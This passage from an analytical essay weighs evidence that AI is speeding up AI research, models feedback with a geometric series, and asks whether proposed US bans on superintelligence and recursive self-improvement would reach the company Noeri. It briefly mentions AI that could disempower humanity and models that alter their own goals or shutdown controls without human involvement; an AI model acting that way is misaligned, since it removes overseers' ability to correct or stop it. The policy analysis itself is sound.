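A single doubling of research speed doesn't yet show that the gains compound. If AI doubled the speed once, three years of research would produce what used to take six (2 + 2 + 2), while if the speed doubled every year, they would produce what used to take fourteen (2 + 4 + 8). The two scenarios are identical in the first year, and METR has measured only about one year.

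Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues for taking the steeper path seriously. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra also thinks Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, which is defined as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In its stock market filing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already passed the company's early warning threshold.

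In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop research from speeding up further, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could still appear. Most of the key evidence is hidden, so readers have to take METR's word that it saw no such limits.

The technologist Ramez Naam doubts that the loop is strong enough. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that it would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. A simple model helps to explain what this means. Suppose each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement r times as large. The total from one initial improvement is

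1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. On this model, Naam's estimate puts r between 0.1 and 0.2. Feedback would then increase each gain by 11% to 25%, which is well worth having but would not cause an explosion.

Naam gives several reasons for a low r: ideas get harder to find, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing. Naam also argued that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, is evidence against that claim, at least for Anthropic. It doesn't settle the value of r, because a faster pace over one year doesn't show how much of each gain came from the one before. Naam wrote that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change the conclusion.

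In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. Recursive self-improvement requires models to build models in a closed loop, each generation to bring bigger gains than the last, and the loop to keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert, who trains language models, thinks friction will prevent all three. As a lab adds agents and computing power to a problem, more of the agents' work is repetition.

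Lambert's main example is that AI can automate only research that is too narrow. Agents are good at lowering a single measure, such as a model's error on a test set. But improving that measure often doesn't make a model more useful to people, and the best researchers make many ideas work together while tracking many measures. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last one to three per cent of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities.

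METR's restriction to well-specified tasks leaves room for this objection, as does an experiment that Salvaggio describes, in which agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers. The agents could do the engineering, but the papers' human authors graded the results and found that the agents had failed to respond to feedback or to start again when an approach was clearly not working. This fits Owen's finding that two leading models could not match a recent training method developed by humans. The agents in such tests may be less capable than the unreleased models that Anthropic's researchers use, so the results may not hold for long.

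The large labs are betting heavily on the other outcome. According to a post reproduced in the introduction to Naam's essay, OpenAI's Noam Brown said getting AI to do AI research is by far the company's top priority, ahead of making models that sell.

Lambert's objection is mildly good news for Noeri. Automatic improvement works best when the task is narrow and success is fairly easy to measure. Deciding an insurer's hail claims correctly is such a task, and it doesn't require an agent that can design its successor.

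Faster progress at the large labs would be harder on Noeri. If prices fell twice as fast as they have recently, a specialised model ten times cheaper than a rented one would keep its advantage for five to six months instead of eleven. This is only an illustration, because METR measured capability, not price. Noeri could move its customers to newer open-weight models, but they would have less time to earn back the cost of each new specialisation.

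### Would a ban on self-improving AI reach Noeri?

Some members of the US Congress have responded to the same evidence by proposing bans. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the broadest, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules.

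Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Noeri's product probably falls outside both parts of this definition, since an agent that reads insurance policies does neither. The first part also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, so it might matter for a very capable open-weight base model, but that would be a problem for everyone who uses the model.

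A greater threat is the part of the bill that bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The first of the six listed is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, argues that this would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors themselves have said today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

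Noeri's system writes tools, generates training data and trains models for each part of a job. That automates at least some AI development, even if it never produces a better general model. Noeri's lawyers could argue that adapting a model to hail claims isn't research, and that the clause refers to the whole process, not a few steps in it. But the company describes its research as "Automate the craft of building AI", which wouldn't help their case.

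According to Reason, the ban would also apply to anyone who possesses, funds or deploys such a system, not just its developer, even if the system is only for internal use. Under a strict reading, the insurer would possess a banned system because it owns its AI, and Menlo and Nvidia would have funded one. A company that only rented a model would be less likely to count as possessing one. The ban could even cover the base model, since doubleAI has already used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to redesign itself. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

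The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Casar has since said that a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement would be an important priority for the next Congress and might attract some Republicans. Such a bill could still apply to Noeri if it reused the wording about automating AI development. It would not cover Noeri's disclosed product if it applied only to systems that get better at improving themselves. Regulators would then need a way to test whether a system does this, such as comparing old and new versions of the loop from the same starting point.

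A third proposal looks safer for Noeri. Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place and a new agency approves it. The same conditions would apply to models that change their main goals, or their containment and shutdown controls, without human involvement. But Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that the agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. These details come from a summary, and the exact definitions could change what the ban covers.

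Human approval of every change would help Noeri argue that its agents don't modify themselves on their own. It is also the slowest step in the loop, and customers who have approved a few hundred sensible changes may want to skip it. An agent that updated its own parameters without approval would be much harder to distinguish from what Khanna wants to ban.
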